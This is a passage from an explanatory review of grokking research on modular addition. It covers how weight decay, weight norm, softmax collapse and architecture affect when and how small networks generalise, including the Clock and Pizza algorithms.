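Nanda and colleagues trained the transformer on 30% of the table's 12,769 cells, using AdamW with a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1. The transformer had no normalisation layers, so its weight norm is easier to interpret than that of many modern networks. It generalised after about 10,000 epochs, each of which was a single step on all the training cells.

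To see what happened during the wait, they calculated two further losses throughout training. The restricted loss keeps only the five frequencies in the output, so it falls as the Fourier solution improves. The excluded loss removes those frequencies and measures the fit on the training cells, so it rises as the network relies more on the Fourier solution for its training answers.

| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Held-out loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
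|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | Falls | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Flat | High | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Low | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Flat |

The Fourier solution therefore forms long before the network generalises. Until then, the remains of the memorising solution produce wrong answers on the held-out cells. Suppose they give a wrong answer a score of 10, while the Fourier solution gives the right answer a score of 8. The network then picks the wrong answer. If the wrong answer's score gradually falls to 8 and the right answer's rises to 10, the network switches to the right answer. Held-out accuracy can therefore jump even though both solutions change smoothly.

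The sum of the squared weights falls steadily during circuit formation and sharply during cleanup, which suggests that weight decay drives both phases. In a more direct test, a network trained without weight decay did not generalise. Its excluded loss never rose, so it apparently never formed the Fourier solution. Networks in some other setups do generalise without weight decay.

The restricted and excluded losses are useful only after training, because they require knowing which frequencies the finished network uses. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on networks' internal mechanisms, describes this as typical of such measures. Nanda and colleagues also say they have no general way to predict when a network will generalise.

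### Why computing the rule can take smaller weights

Varma and colleagues explain the switch by comparing how much weight norm each solution needs. Their argument starts from cross-entropy, the loss in these experiments, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right answer. If the score of the right answer exceeds each of the 112 others by $s$, the loss is

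$$\ln(1 + 112\,e^{-s}).$$

The loss is 4.73 for $s=0$, about 0.005 for $s=10$ and about $2\times10^{-7}$ for $s=20$, but it never reaches zero. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, multiplying all its scores by a number above 1 always lowers the loss, and a network usually does this by enlarging its weights. Weight decay stops this growth when enlarging the weights further would increase the penalty by more than it lowered the loss.

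A circuit is a part of a network that computes the answer in a particular way. Varma and colleagues call a circuit efficient if it needs little weight norm to produce a given score. If a network contains a memorising circuit and a more efficient generalising one, strengthening the generalising circuit and weakening the memorising one can reduce the norm while keeping the scores on the training examples the same. This lowers the penalised loss even though training accuracy was already perfect.

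They made this precise in a simplified model. Multiplying all the weights of a ReLU network with $\kappa$ layers and no biases by a number $c$ multiplies its output by $c^\kappa$. A circuit with norm $P$ at strength 1 should therefore have a norm of about $w^{1/\kappa}P$ at strength $w$. Varma and colleagues proved that if the circuits give identical scores on the training data and $\kappa$ is at least 2, the minimum of the penalised loss uses only the most efficient one. If $\kappa$ is below 2, every circuit keeps a strength proportional to

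$$P^{-2\kappa/(2-\kappa)}.$$

Their simulation used $\kappa = 1.2$ and gave the generalising circuit a norm of 1 and the memorising circuit a norm of 2. The exponent is then -3, so the generalising circuit is eight times as strong as the memorising one at the minimum.

The delay arises because the generalising circuit is slower to learn. In the simulation, it began to grow noticeably only around step 2,500. When both circuits learned equally fast, the held-out loss fell together with the training loss. When the generalising circuit was less efficient, the held-out loss stayed high throughout.

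### The critical dataset size

Memorising more examples takes a larger weight norm, whereas the Fourier solution already gives the right answer for a new example and does not have to change. Varma and colleagues concluded that memorising should be more efficient on a small training set and computing the rule more efficient on a large one, with a critical dataset size in between.

Suppose for simplicity that every memorised example adds the same amount $M$ to the squared norm at strength 1, while the generalising circuit has a squared norm of $G$ however many examples there are. If both circuits fit the $D$ training examples equally well, their penalties at strength $w$ are

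$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\,M D\,w^{2/\kappa} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\lambda}{2}\,G\,w^{2/\kappa}.$$

The generalising circuit has the smaller penalty if $D$ is greater than

$$D_{\text{crit}} = \frac{G}{M}.$$

The decay strength $\lambda$ cancels out, so in this model stronger decay makes the network generalise sooner but does not change which solution has the lower penalised loss. A crossover requires only that the memorising norm rise with $D$, but a very small table might not have enough cells to reach it.

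The critical size should also depend on the modulus, because the network has to place every number on its circles. For addition modulo 401, Nanda and colleagues found that the network did not generalise during training on 10% of the table. That is about 16,000 examples, four times as many as were enough modulo 113. With 20% of the table, the network generalised immediately.

### Experiments near the critical size

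Varma and colleagues first measured the norm of each kind of circuit separately, using addition modulo 113. To measure memorisation alone, they trained networks on random answers, which have no rule to learn. To measure the generalising circuit, they trained networks on large parts of the table and kept only those whose scores came almost entirely from the Fourier solution. As predicted, memorising networks needed a larger norm to reach a given score when the training set was larger, and generalising ones did not. However, the norms varied a lot between random starts, and some memorising networks were more efficient than some generalising ones.

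Varma and colleagues also predicted that a network could lose its ability to generalise. They trained networks on the whole table, then continued training on only a small part of it. When that part was below a certain size, accuracy on the other cells fell from 100% to nearly zero, although the network had seen nothing that contradicted the rule. They call this ungrokking. The size at which it happened barely depended on the strength of the decay, as predicted. They found similar results for most of the nine other operations they tested.

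Like the tests of golden networks on formal languages, this experiment starts training from a solution that is already correct everywhere. In modular addition, whether the solution survives weight decay depends on the amount of data. With only a few hundred cells to fit, memorising them takes less norm than computing the rule, so the penalised loss is lower for memorisation than for the correct solution.

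Near the critical size, the two circuits might instead coexist and give partial generalisation. To look for this, Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks from random starts, each on 1,500 to 2,050 examples (12–16% of the table). At least six ended with partial generalisation, including one with 83% held-out accuracy. Many others stayed at an intermediate accuracy for millions of epochs before generalising fully. One network stayed at about 55% for ten million epochs, until its weight norm suddenly dropped and its accuracy rose to 100%, probably because training had found a more efficient generalising circuit.

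The simplified model does not account for these mixtures. It predicts that only one circuit survives when $\kappa$ is at least 2, as it is in a ReLU network with two or more layers. The critical size also depends on the weights from which training starts. Networks that started from random weights reached about 70% accuracy with roughly 2,000 examples, but networks that had already generalised kept that accuracy with only 800–1,000. The networks that had already generalised also ended with a lower training loss than networks trained from random weights on the same amount of data. So some of the randomly started networks that failed to generalise had not reached the best available solution, and their failure does not show that the penalised loss favoured memorising.

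An experiment modulo 53 is harder to fit into this account. Nanda and colleagues trained networks on 30% of that table, about 840 examples. The networks generalised with a decay of 5 but not with a decay of 1. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the smaller table is easier to memorise, so the rule has a lower penalised loss than memorisation only when the decay is stronger. This explanation cannot be right if the critical size does not depend on the decay. The networks with weaker decay might have needed more time, but the reported experiments do not settle the question.

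### Weight norm and the length of the delay

*Omnigrok* explains the delay through the weight norm of the whole network, without dividing the network into circuits. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark fixed the norm at a range of values, minimised the training loss at each one, and recorded the held-out loss of the resulting network. Plotted against the norm, the training loss formed an L-shaped curve, high for very small norms and close to zero for all larger ones. The held-out loss formed a U-shaped curve, with its minimum at an intermediate norm $w_c$.

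A network that starts with a larger norm than $w_c$ can fit the training data without moving far, and then has almost no gradient from the data. If only weight decay moves it from there, its norm shrinks exponentially. With AdamW, learning rate $\eta$ and decay $\gamma$, the number of steps from a norm of $w_0$ to $w_c$ is about

$$\frac{\ln(w_0/w_c)}{\eta\gamma}.$$

Halving the decay should therefore double the delay. In *Omnigrok*'s experiments with a transformer on addition modulo 113, the delay was inversely proportional to the decay over roughly two orders of magnitude. Nanda and colleagues give about 3,000 epochs for a decay of 0.3, 5,000–10,000 for a decay of 1 and 20,000 for a decay of 3. But they state that less decay makes generalisation slower, so the first and last figures are evidently swapped. With these corrected, the decay multiplied by the number of epochs is 6,000, 5,000–10,000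 and 9,000, which is roughly constant.

The formula alone still gives too short a delay for modular addition. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay of 1, decay alone would halve the norm in about 700 steps. Circuit formation took 8,000 steps. In that time, decay alone would have made every weight about 3,000 times smaller. A network with such small weights could not fit the data, so the gradient from the data must have counteracted most of the decay.

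*Omnigrok* explains this with a simplified model of learning to represent numbers. While the representation is poor, the network needs large weights to fit the training cells. As the weights shrink, the network reaches the corner of the L, where the training loss starts to rise. The gradient there pushes towards both larger weights and a better representation, which allows smaller weights. The network then moves along this boundary until it generalises. The time this takes is still inversely proportional to the decay, and is longer with less data. Raw images of handwritten digits are already a fairly good representation, which explains why grokking doesn't normally occur on them.

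If a large norm is what allows memorisation, limiting the norm from the start should remove the delay. *Omnigrok* reports an experiment that held the norm at 0.8 times its usual starting value. Accuracy on the training and held-out cells then improved almost together. Weights therefore don't have to shrink gradually for a network to generalise, as long as they are small enough. The efficiency account offers a natural explanation, which is that a memorising circuit with a limited norm cannot produce high enough scores on all the training examples.

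The U shape is an observation that Liu, Michaud and Tegmark describe as common but not provably universal. They estimate that networks need at least about 25% of the table, or 3,200 examples, to generalise. But in Varma and colleagues' experiments near the critical size, some networks generalised from about half as many examples after millions of epochs.

### Drifting towards a smaller norm

*A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir, 2025) proves a theorem that gives the clearest mathematical version of the two-stage explanation. It studies gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, on a loss with an L2 penalty of strength $\lambda$.

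The earlier linear example, in which two weights must sum to 2, shows the mechanism. Suppose the data loss is $\frac{1}{2}(w_1+w_2-2)^2$, the weights start at $(3,-3)$, and $\lambda = 0.001$. The sum reaches almost exactly 2 within about 5 units of time, which brings the weights close to $(4,-2)$. Only the penalty affects the difference between the weights, which shrinks at a rate of $\lambda$ times its size. By time 5,000 the weights are about $(1.02, 0.98)$. The fit stays nearly perfect throughout this drift, while the squared norm falls from 20 to 2.

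Boursier and colleagues proved that the same happens for a wide class of smooth losses when $\lambda$ is very small. At first, the weights move as they would without the penalty and converge to a set of points that minimise the data loss, typically to zero in a large network. After a time of order $1/\lambda$, they drift along this set in the direction that reduces the norm fastest. The drift leads towards points where, to first order, no small movement along the set would reduce the norm. These points need not have the smallest norm in the set.

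The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the drift improves generalisation. In the linear example, suppose the training example has both inputs equal to 1. If the correct output is $x_1+x_2$, the drift improves the prediction for the new input $(1,0)$ from 4 to 1.02, close to the correct value of 1. But if the correct output is $4x_1-2x_2$, the correct value for that input is 4, and the same drift leads away from the exact solution.

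When the true answer has a small norm, the drift can recover it. Boursier and colleagues showed this with a 20-by-20 matrix of rank 3, half of whose entries were hidden. They fitted the visible entries with a product of two matrices, using a weight decay of 0.001. After about one unit of time, the product fitted the visible entries well but predicted the hidden ones poorly. Much later, all but three of its singular values shrank towards zero, and it matched the original matrix. This happened because an L2 penalty on the factors of a matrix favours a low-rank product.

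The theorem does not cover modular addition with cross-entropy. Its proof assumes that without a penalty the weights would settle at a finite point, but under cross-entropy they would keep growing once every training answer was correct. The proof also requires smooth functions, which rules out ReLU units, and does not cover AdamW. An earlier theorem by Lyu and colleagues from 2023 does apply to some classification problems. Under that theorem, networks that start with very large weights switch between two kinds of solution at a time of order $\lambda^{-1}\log\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the scale of the starting weights. This has the same form as the delay in *Omnigrok*.

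Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, point out that with weight decay the cross-entropy training loss can level off well above zero, because a network can be right about every training example without being confident. In their 20 runs of a one-layer ReLU network on addition modulo 31, the training loss changed by less than 8% between updates 4,500 and 12,000, and every training answer stayed correct. Over the same period, held-out accuracy rose from zero to above 90%, and the share of the hidden units' variation that depended only on the sum $a+b$ grew from about 2% to 12%. In experiments with a small transformer, the training loss even rose while the network learned to generalise.

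These results confirm that a network can make hidden progress while its training loss is flat, but they do not fit the idea that the network drifts among solutions with zero loss. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan also proved that features can improve while the loss is flat, though only from specially constructed starting weights. Both the proofs and the experiments used fixed-length steps instead of AdamW. These steps keep moving the weights however small the gradient becomes, so the timing may differ under more common optimisers.

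### Is the Fourier solution the simplest rule?

The efficiency account compares the Fourier solution only with memorising, not with other ways of computing the rule. The Fourier solution has a smaller norm than a lookup table, but that doesn't make it the shortest program for modular addition. An expression such as `(a+b)%113` hardly grows with the modulus, whereas a network that uses the Fourier solution has to learn a cosine and a sine for every number at each frequency it uses, so it has more to store when the modulus is larger.

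The version of the Fourier solution with the shortest description may not be the one with the smallest norm. Modulo 113, one frequency is enough to give the right answer the highest score for every pair of numbers, and a network with one frequency has less to store than one with five. But at any single frequency, the best wrong answer scores only 0.0015 less than the right one. To widen this gap to 20, the network would have to multiply its scores by about 13,000. Several frequencies together separate the answers much better, so the network can reach a low cross-entropy with smaller weights.

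Kumar and Sankaranarayanan describe a theorem by Morwani and colleagues about networks with one hidden layer of units that square their input, trained on the whole table. It applies to sufficiently wide networks with a fixed norm, which is different from the usual weight norm. In the networks that separate the right answer from the others by the largest margin, each unit has a single frequency, and together the units use every available frequency. Modulo 113, there would be 56 frequencies.

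## Can networks generalise on modular arithmetic without weight decay or with growing weights?

Networks can generalise on modular arithmetic without weight decay. In several experiments they did so while their weight norm grew, so a falling norm is not necessary. Most of these networks had other help, such as more training data, a teacher or a different loss. Without such help, weight decay often determines whether a network generalises at all on a small training set. One explanation is that weight decay prevents a numerical failure that would stop training. If so, it need not favour simple solutions.

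### More data or a teacher

Power and colleagues' best-known run, trained on half of a division table, generalised without weight decay after about a million steps. In *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks*, Hwang and Park (2026) trained a two-layer network on 80% of the addition table without weight decay, and it answered all the held-out cells correctly. In their view, a network generalises when it learns the symmetries of the task, such as $a+b=b+a$, and weight decay then mainly compresses the representation it has already found.

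The large training fraction limits what this run can show. For a held-out cell $a+b$, there is an 80% chance that the training set contains $b+a$. A network that merely treats its two inputs alike could therefore fill in about 80% of the held-out cells without having learned to add. At the 30% fraction of Hwang and Park's main experiments, which used a weight decay of 1, it could fill in only about 30% of them this way. Hwang and Park also don't report the weight norm for the run without decay, so the run is not evidence about growing weights.

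Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025) did measure the norm in *When Data Falls Short*. They trained a small transformer, the teacher, on 35% of the table modulo 113 until it generalised. They then trained a student on the table modulo 107 using distillation, which rewards matching the teacher's output probabilities as well as giving the right answers.

| Share of the student's table | Teacher | With weight decay | Without weight decay |
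|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | No | Generalised | Did not generalise in 15,000 steps |
| 30% | Yes | Generalised | Generalised |
| 20% | No | Did not generalise in 30,000 steps | Did not generalise in 30,000 steps |
| 20% | Yes | Generalised | Generalised, but less well |

In the students trained without decay, the weight norm rose throughout training, so a network can move to a generalising solution while its weights grow. But the teacher had already generalised, and its probabilities can carry information about addition that the answers alone do not. The students didn't have to discover the rule from their own share of the table, so their success is weak evidence of what a network would find without a teacher. With 30% of the table and no teacher, networks still needed weight decay to generalise.

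### Penalties on other norms

A network may also generalise under a penalty that allows the L2 norm to grow. In *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025) trained a network with one hidden layer on 40% of the addition table modulo 97. They replaced the L2 penalty with either an L1 penalty, which favours sparse weights, or a penalty on the sum of the singular values of the weight matrices, which favours low rank. Both led to delayed generalisation, as an L2 penalty did. Under the L1 penalty, the network generalised even though the L2 norm increased.

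The L1 and L2 norms can move in opposite directions because concentrating the weights affects them differently. Replacing ten weights of 0.2 with a single weight of 1 lowers the L1 norm from 2 to 1 but raises the L2 norm from about 0.63 to 1. If both settings fit the data equally well, an L1 penalty favours the single weight.

Notsawo and colleagues also proved that the two-stage account extends to many penalties besides L2. Under conditions on the loss at the start of training, the second stage, in which the penalty falls, takes a number of steps proportional to $1/(\eta\lambda)$. As with weight decay, the second stage leads to generalisation only if the solutions that the penalty favours generalise.

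In the same paper, an L2 penalty favours the wrong solutions when the task is to recover 100 coefficients, only five of them non-zero, from 30 examples. With an L1 penalty, gradient descent fits the examples first and recovers the coefficients much later. With an L2 penalty, the error also drops suddenly as the norm falls, but it never gets close to zero, because the solution with the smallest L2 norm is not the sparse one. Notsawo and colleagues call this drop without recovery "grokking without understanding".

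Depth can replace the penalty in linear sparse recovery. If each coefficient is a product of two or more weights that start out small, gradient descent recovers the sparse solution without any penalty. This result does not cover modular arithmetic. Also, a network that starts with tiny weights has to enlarge some of them to fit anything, so growth from a small start is weak evidence against a preference for small norms.

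The modular-addition result is stronger. It shows that a network can generalise without a falling L2 norm, but not that it can do so without any penalty on its weights, because L1 and low-rank penalties also pull weights towards zero.

### How rounding errors can stop learning

In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) trained networks without weight decay. They argue that such networks often fail on small training sets because rounding errors stop them from learning.

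The problem begins once the network has fitted its training data. As in the efficiency account, gradient descent can then keep lowering the cross-entropy just by enlarging the weights, which scales up all the scores without changing any answer. Prieto and colleagues found that, after training accuracy reached 100%, the updates pointed largely in the direction that enlarges the weights. In the output layers, the cosine of the angle between the update and the weights rose to as much as 0.9, where 1 would mean pure enlargement.

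The larger scores then go into the softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities. If $z_k$ is the score of answer $k$ and $y$ is the right answer, its probability is

$$p_y = \frac{e^{z_y}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}.$$

Suppose that, modulo 113, the right answer leads each of the others by $s$. Dividing the top and bottom by $e^{z_y}$ gives $1/(1+112e^{-s})$. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding anything below about $6\times10^{-8}$ to 1 leaves exactly 1. The terms for the wrong answers disappear from the sum once $s$ is large enough:

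| Number format | Significant binary digits | Lead at which one wrong answer's term vanishes |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 11 | 7.6 |
| 32-bit | 24 | 16.6 |
| 64-bit | 53 | 36.7 |

(If the computer adds up all 112 small terms before adding the 1, the lead has to be about 5 larger.)

When all these terms have vanished, the computed probability is exactly 1 and the loss is exactly 0. The gradient for the right answer's score is $p_y - 1$, so it is also 0. Prieto and colleagues call this softmax collapse. The scores of the wrong answers still receive tiny gradients, but these don't seem to be enough for the network to keep generalising. When the researchers artificially set the right answer's gradient to zero, generalisation stopped in much the same way.

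They looked for the collapse in a network with two hidden layers, trained on addition modulo 113 without weight decay. When the network was trained on 40% of the table, the collapse happened before it made any progress on the held-out cells. With larger fractions, the network began to generalise but stopped when the collapse set in. Computing the softmax with 64-bit numbers delayed the collapse and let held-out accuracy rise further, while 16-bit numbers made the collapse happen earlier. With 40% of the table, the network did not generalise even with 64-bit numbers.

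### Two ways to keep learning

Prieto and colleagues' first remedy, StableMax, replaces the exponential in the softmax with a function that grows much more slowly:

$$s(x) = \begin{cases} x+1 & \text{if } x \ge 0,\\ \dfrac{1}{1-x} & \text{if } x < 0.\end{cases}$$

If the right answer scores $x$ and a wrong one scores $-x$, softmax in 32-bit arithmetic loses the wrong answer's term once $x$ exceeds about 8.3. StableMax keeps it until $x$ is about 4,095. With StableMax as the only change, the network generalised from 40% of the table without weight decay, while its norm rose substantially. This is the best counterexample because the network had no teacher, no penalty and no unusually large share of the table.

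The second remedy changes the gradient. At each step, an optimiser called ⊥Grad removes the part of the gradient that would only lengthen or shorten the weight vector:

$$\nabla_\perp L = \nabla L - \frac{\theta^\top\nabla L}{\theta^\top\theta}\,\theta.$$

For example, if the weights are $(3, 4)$ and the gradient is $(-1, -2)$, the remaining part is $(0.32, -0.24)$, which is at right angles to the weights. A small step along it turns the weight vector but hardly changes its length. On subtraction modulo 113, a transformer trained this way reached 100% held-out accuracy within 400 steps, with no initial period of memorisation.

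These results suggest that weight decay keeps the network learning, whether or not it favours one solution over another. Decay shrinks the weights along the same direction in which gradient descent enlarges them. Once decay has stopped this growth, only changes in the direction of the weights can lower the penalised loss.

Prieto and colleagues also found evidence that the delay in generalising depends on how easily the network can memorise. Each number is usually encoded as a list of 113 entries, all 0 except for a single 1. They used a random string of 14 binary digits instead, which made memorising harder. Training and held-out accuracy then rose together without weight decay.

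### Is numerical failure the whole explanation?

Softmax collapse probably explains why some runs stop improving, but the experiments don't show that rounding errors are the only reason weight decay helps. StableMax changes the loss as well as the arithmetic. As the right answer's lead grows, the gradient shrinks exponentially under softmax but much more slowly under StableMax. A network with StableMax may generalise because it keeps receiving useful gradients, and might do so even without rounding errors. Changing only the number format tests the effect of rounding more directly, and switching to 64-bit arithmetic did not make the network trained on 40% of the table generalise.

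The distillation study gives another reason for doubt. Singh and colleagues used StableMax and concluded that weight decay mainly prevents floating-point errors. But without weight decay or a teacher, their transformer still failed to generalise from 30% of the table. It may have needed more than 15,000 steps, but avoiding those errors was evidently not enough in that time.

Fast generalisation with ⊥Grad is ambiguous for a different reason. Under plain gradient descent, each small ⊥Grad step is at right angles to the weights, so the norm stays almost constant. *Omnigrok* had already removed most of the delay in generalisation by fixing the norm directly, so the ⊥Grad result fits both accounts.

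Prieto and colleagues also explain why some shallow networks generalise without weight decay when they train with squared error. Squared error rises when scores overshoot their targets, so training does not keep enlarging the scores. But networks with more than one hidden layer did not generalise in the same settings, which suggests that stopping this growth is not always enough.

A more basic gap is that keeping a network learning does not explain why it should learn the rule. It could go on improving its memorised answers instead. Prieto and colleagues refer to a 2020 theorem by Lyu and Li that may supply the missing preference. For a network with $L$ layers in which multiplying the weights by $c$ multiplies the scores by $c^L$, the normalised margin is

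$$\gamma = \min_i \frac{z_{y_i} - \max_{k\ne y_i} z_k}{\|\theta\|^L},$$

where $i$ runs over the training examples. This is the smallest lead of any right answer, adjusted for the size of the weights. Merely enlarging the weights leaves it unchanged. Lyu and Li showed that gradient descent nevertheless keeps increasing the normalised margin after the network has fitted its data, so it moves towards weights that achieve a larger lead for the same norm.

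This is close to what Varma and colleagues call efficiency. Gradient descent can therefore favour efficient solutions without weight decay, even while the weight norm keeps growing. On this reading, softmax collapse stops this process early, and weight decay lets it continue. The theorem assumes exact arithmetic and may not extend to StableMax, whose loss falls more slowly as scores grow.

A rising norm therefore also does not refute the efficiency account, although Singh and colleagues claim that it does. Suppose that a two-layer network needs a norm of 20 to score every right answer 10 points above the wrong ones by memorising, but a norm of only 10 to do so by computing the rule. Without weight decay, training might raise that margin to 90. Multiplying the scores of such a network by nine takes three times the norm, so the rule would now need a norm of 30 and memorising would need 60.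 The network can switch from memorising to the rule while its norm rises from 20 to 30, and the rule is still the more efficient solution. Testing the account requires comparing memorising and generalising networks that produce the same scores, as Varma and colleagues did, whereas the counterexamples show how the norm changes over time.

### What happens when the norm cannot change?

Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, answered critics of the weight-norm account with an intervention. They trained a two-layer network on 40% of the addition table modulo 59, using AdamW with a weight decay of 1. In ordinary training, the norm rose while the network memorised and then fell, and the network generalised when the norm had fallen to about 54.6. This critical norm varied by only 1–2% when the training fraction changed from 30% to 65%. It depended more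 on weight decay, falling to about 49 with a decay of 3 and rising to about 63 with a decay of 0.3.

They then repeated the training from the same starting weights, but after memorisation they rescaled all the weights at every step to keep the norm at a chosen multiple of the critical value. The table gives the median number of steps before held-out accuracy reached 90%, over 16 runs:

| Multiple of the critical norm | Norm | Steps, learning rate 0.001 | Steps, learning rate 0.008 |
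|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 46.4 | 1,492 | 587 |
| 1.00 | 54.6 | 4,077 | 1,256 |
| 1.15 | 62.8 | 13,426 | 8,007 |
| 1.30 | 71.0 | 27,925 | 16,893 |

Networks generalised at every norm in the table, but took much longer at larger norms. The delay was roughly proportional to $e^{7.6\rho}$ for $\rho$ from 0.85 to 1.25, where $\rho$ is the norm divided by the critical norm, so each increase of 10% of the critical norm about doubled it. At $\rho = 1.30$ the delay was shorter than this formula predicts. Three other moduli, 41, 53 and 71, gave similar exponents, but Truong and colleagues have no theory that predicts the value.

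A larger norm also makes each step turn the weight vector by a smaller angle, which could by itself slow learning. This effect seems too weak to explain the delays in the table. Going from the smallest norm to the largest reduces the angle by about a third, yet the delay grows 19-fold at the lower learning rate. Raising the learning rate eightfold shortens the delay by a factor of only 1.7 to 3.2.

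The experiment therefore shows that the norm strongly affects when this network generalises. It does not show that the norm determines the solution, because Truong and colleagues measured held-out accuracy and did not compare the rules that networks learned at different norms. In ordinary training, the Fourier structure in the embeddings (the network's internal codes for the numbers) strengthened as the norm fell, but they describe this only as a correlation. Networks also generalised above the critical norm, which counts against the idea that the generalising solution exists only near one norm. There may be a lower limit, since a network trained modulo 31 and held at 0.85 times its critical norm memorised the training cells but did not generalise in the time allowed.

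Weight decay stayed on during these runs, but the clamp largely cancelled it. Decay shrinks all the weights by the same factor, and the clamp then scales them back up. The networks in effect trained at a fixed norm without weight decay, and they generalised. This is consistent with Prieto and colleagues' account, since a fixed norm also prevents a network from enlarging its outputs indefinitely. The two accounts could share a mechanism, because larger weights allow larger outputs, which leave less gradient to learn from. Combining the clamp with StableMax would help separate the two accounts.

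The delay law suggests that without weight decay, a network whose norm keeps growing might be slowing down rather than permanently stuck, unless softmax collapse has stopped it entirely. If Truong and colleagues had stopped training at 20,000 steps, they would have concluded, as they did in earlier work, that a norm of 1.30 times the critical value prevents generalisation at the lower learning rate.

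The law also has limits, as earlier results on normalisation would suggest. In a small attention network without normalisation, the delay rose even more steeply with the norm, from 718 steps at 0.85 times the critical norm to almost 100,000 at 1.20 times. With layer normalisation, holding the norm of any one group of weights above its usual value delayed generalisation by at most about a factor of two. Truong and colleagues conclude that the norm controls the timing only where it sets the scale of the network's outputs. StableMax changes how scores become probabilities, so a norm that slows an ordinary network may not slow one with StableMax. The norm is not the only influence even among ordinary networks, since Truong and colleagues cite work by Minegishi and colleagues in which a sparse network generalised faster than a dense one with the same norm.

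### Generalisation that does not last

A network that generalises without weight decay may later stop generalising. In *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, Prakash and Martin (2026) trained a network on 1,000 images of handwritten digits for ten million steps with no weight decay. Its accuracy on new images began to rise after about 100,000 steps and peaked after about a million. It then fell to about 50%, while training accuracy remained perfect. With a weight decay of 0.01, the later decline was slight.

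This decline differs from the ungrokking that Varma and colleagues produced, because the training set stayed the same throughout. Softmax collapse cannot explain it either, since the network used squared error and 64-bit arithmetic. Prakash and Martin link the decline to a few abnormally large components in the weight matrices. They detect these components by shuffling the entries of a matrix and checking whether its largest singular values still exceed what random entries would produce. The anomalies appeared only in the late phase, and there were more of them without weight decay. In the first layer, some of the strongest patterns came to resemble individual digits, which suggests the network had started to memorise particular examples.

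Prakash and Martin also report a late collapse in a transformer trained on modular addition. However, they compared runs with and without weight decay only for the digit classifier, so it is not known whether decay would protect the Fourier solution in the same way. This matters for the counterexamples because most of those runs were much shorter and may have ended before a collapse could appear. Singh and colleagues, for instance, trained for at most 30,000 steps, whereas the digit classifier was still improving at several hundred thousand.

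## When several solutions generalise, which one does weight decay favour?

Among solutions that generalise, weight decay favours those that use small weights to score the right answers well above the wrong ones. These solutions don't always have the shortest descriptions, as the choice of frequencies in modular addition shows. Networks trained with the same weight decay can also learn different rules, or different versions of one rule, depending on their architecture, starting weights and training algorithm.

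### Two ways to add on a circle

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, describe two algorithms that both place numbers on a circle. The Clock is the Fourier solution that Nanda and colleagues found, which adds the two angles. The Pizza works inside the circle instead. To add 3 and 4 modulo 5, it does the following:

1. It places 3 at 216° and 4 at 288°, as the Clock does.
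2. It takes the midpoint between the two points. This lies in the direction 252°, at a distance of 0.81 from the centre.
3. It doubles the direction, which gives 504°. This is the same as 144°, the angle for 2.
4. It compares this angle with the angle for each possible answer and multiplies the scores by the midpoint's distance from the centre.

The doubling is necessary because pairs with the same sum can have midpoints on opposite sides of the centre. For 0 and 2, the midpoint lies in the direction 72°, opposite 252°, and doubling either direction gives 144°. A network can approximate the doubling with absolute values, since $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is close to $\cos 2t$, and two ReLU units can compute each absolute value. The Clock, by contrast, has to multiply the coordinates of one number by those of the other.

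With $\omega$ again standing for the angle per number, the scores for an answer $c$ are

$$\text{Clock: } \cos(\omega(a+b-c)) \qquad \text{Pizza: } \left|\cos\frac{\omega(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos(\omega(a+b-c)).$$

The extra factor in the Pizza is the midpoint's distance from the centre. It makes the right answer's score depend on how far apart the two numbers are:

| Sum modulo 5 | Clock, either frequency | Pizza, 72° per number | Pizza, 144° per number |
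|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 + 4 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.31 |
| 0 + 2 | 1 | 0.31 | 0.81 |

When two numbers lie almost opposite each other on a circle, their midpoint is so close to the centre that its direction is hard to read. A second circle helps because it puts different pairs opposite each other. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle of a trained Pizza network, its accuracy on the sums was only 32.8%.

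They used two measures to tell the algorithms apart. The first compares how an answer's score responds to small changes in each input's internal code. The Pizza adds the two codes, so the responses are the same, whereas in the Clock each response depends on the other input. The average cosine similarity between the responses was 0.99 in a typical Pizza network and 0.33 in a typical Clock network. The second is the share of the variation in the right answer's score that remains among input pairs with the same difference $a-b$. It was 0.17 for the Pizza network and 0.85 for the Clock network.

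### What shifts a network from Clock to Pizza

The choice depended strongly on attention, the part of a transformer that can multiply information from different inputs. Zhong and colleagues blended ordinary attention with a fixed version that treats both inputs equally. Networks tended to learn the Clock when the blend was mostly ordinary attention and the Pizza when it was mostly fixed. Wider networks needed a larger share of ordinary attention before they tended to learn the Clock, perhaps because extra width helps the ReLU layers more than attention.

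The main experiments all used AdamW with a decay of 2, training on 80% of the addition table modulo 59, so networks can learn either algorithm under strong weight decay. Weight decay may still have favoured one algorithm in each network, because changing the architecture also changes the norm that each algorithm needs. If attention allows multiplication with smaller weights, the Clock may have the smaller norm in one network and the Pizza in another. Testing this would mean comparing the norms of both algorithms in the same architecture at equal scores.

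Architecture did not fully determine which algorithm a network learned. Zhong and colleagues trained networks of width 1,024 with ordinary attention and found a Pizza network after several tries. Many other networks used neither algorithm in a recognisable form. Of the transformers that answered every held-out sum correctly, only 34% of those with one layer and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers arranged the numbers in clean circles internally. Some of the others arranged them along lines or three-dimensional curves. The test for circles was strict, so some networks that failed it may still have used a version of the Fourier solution, but the results show that perfect accuracy alone does not identify the rule a network learned.

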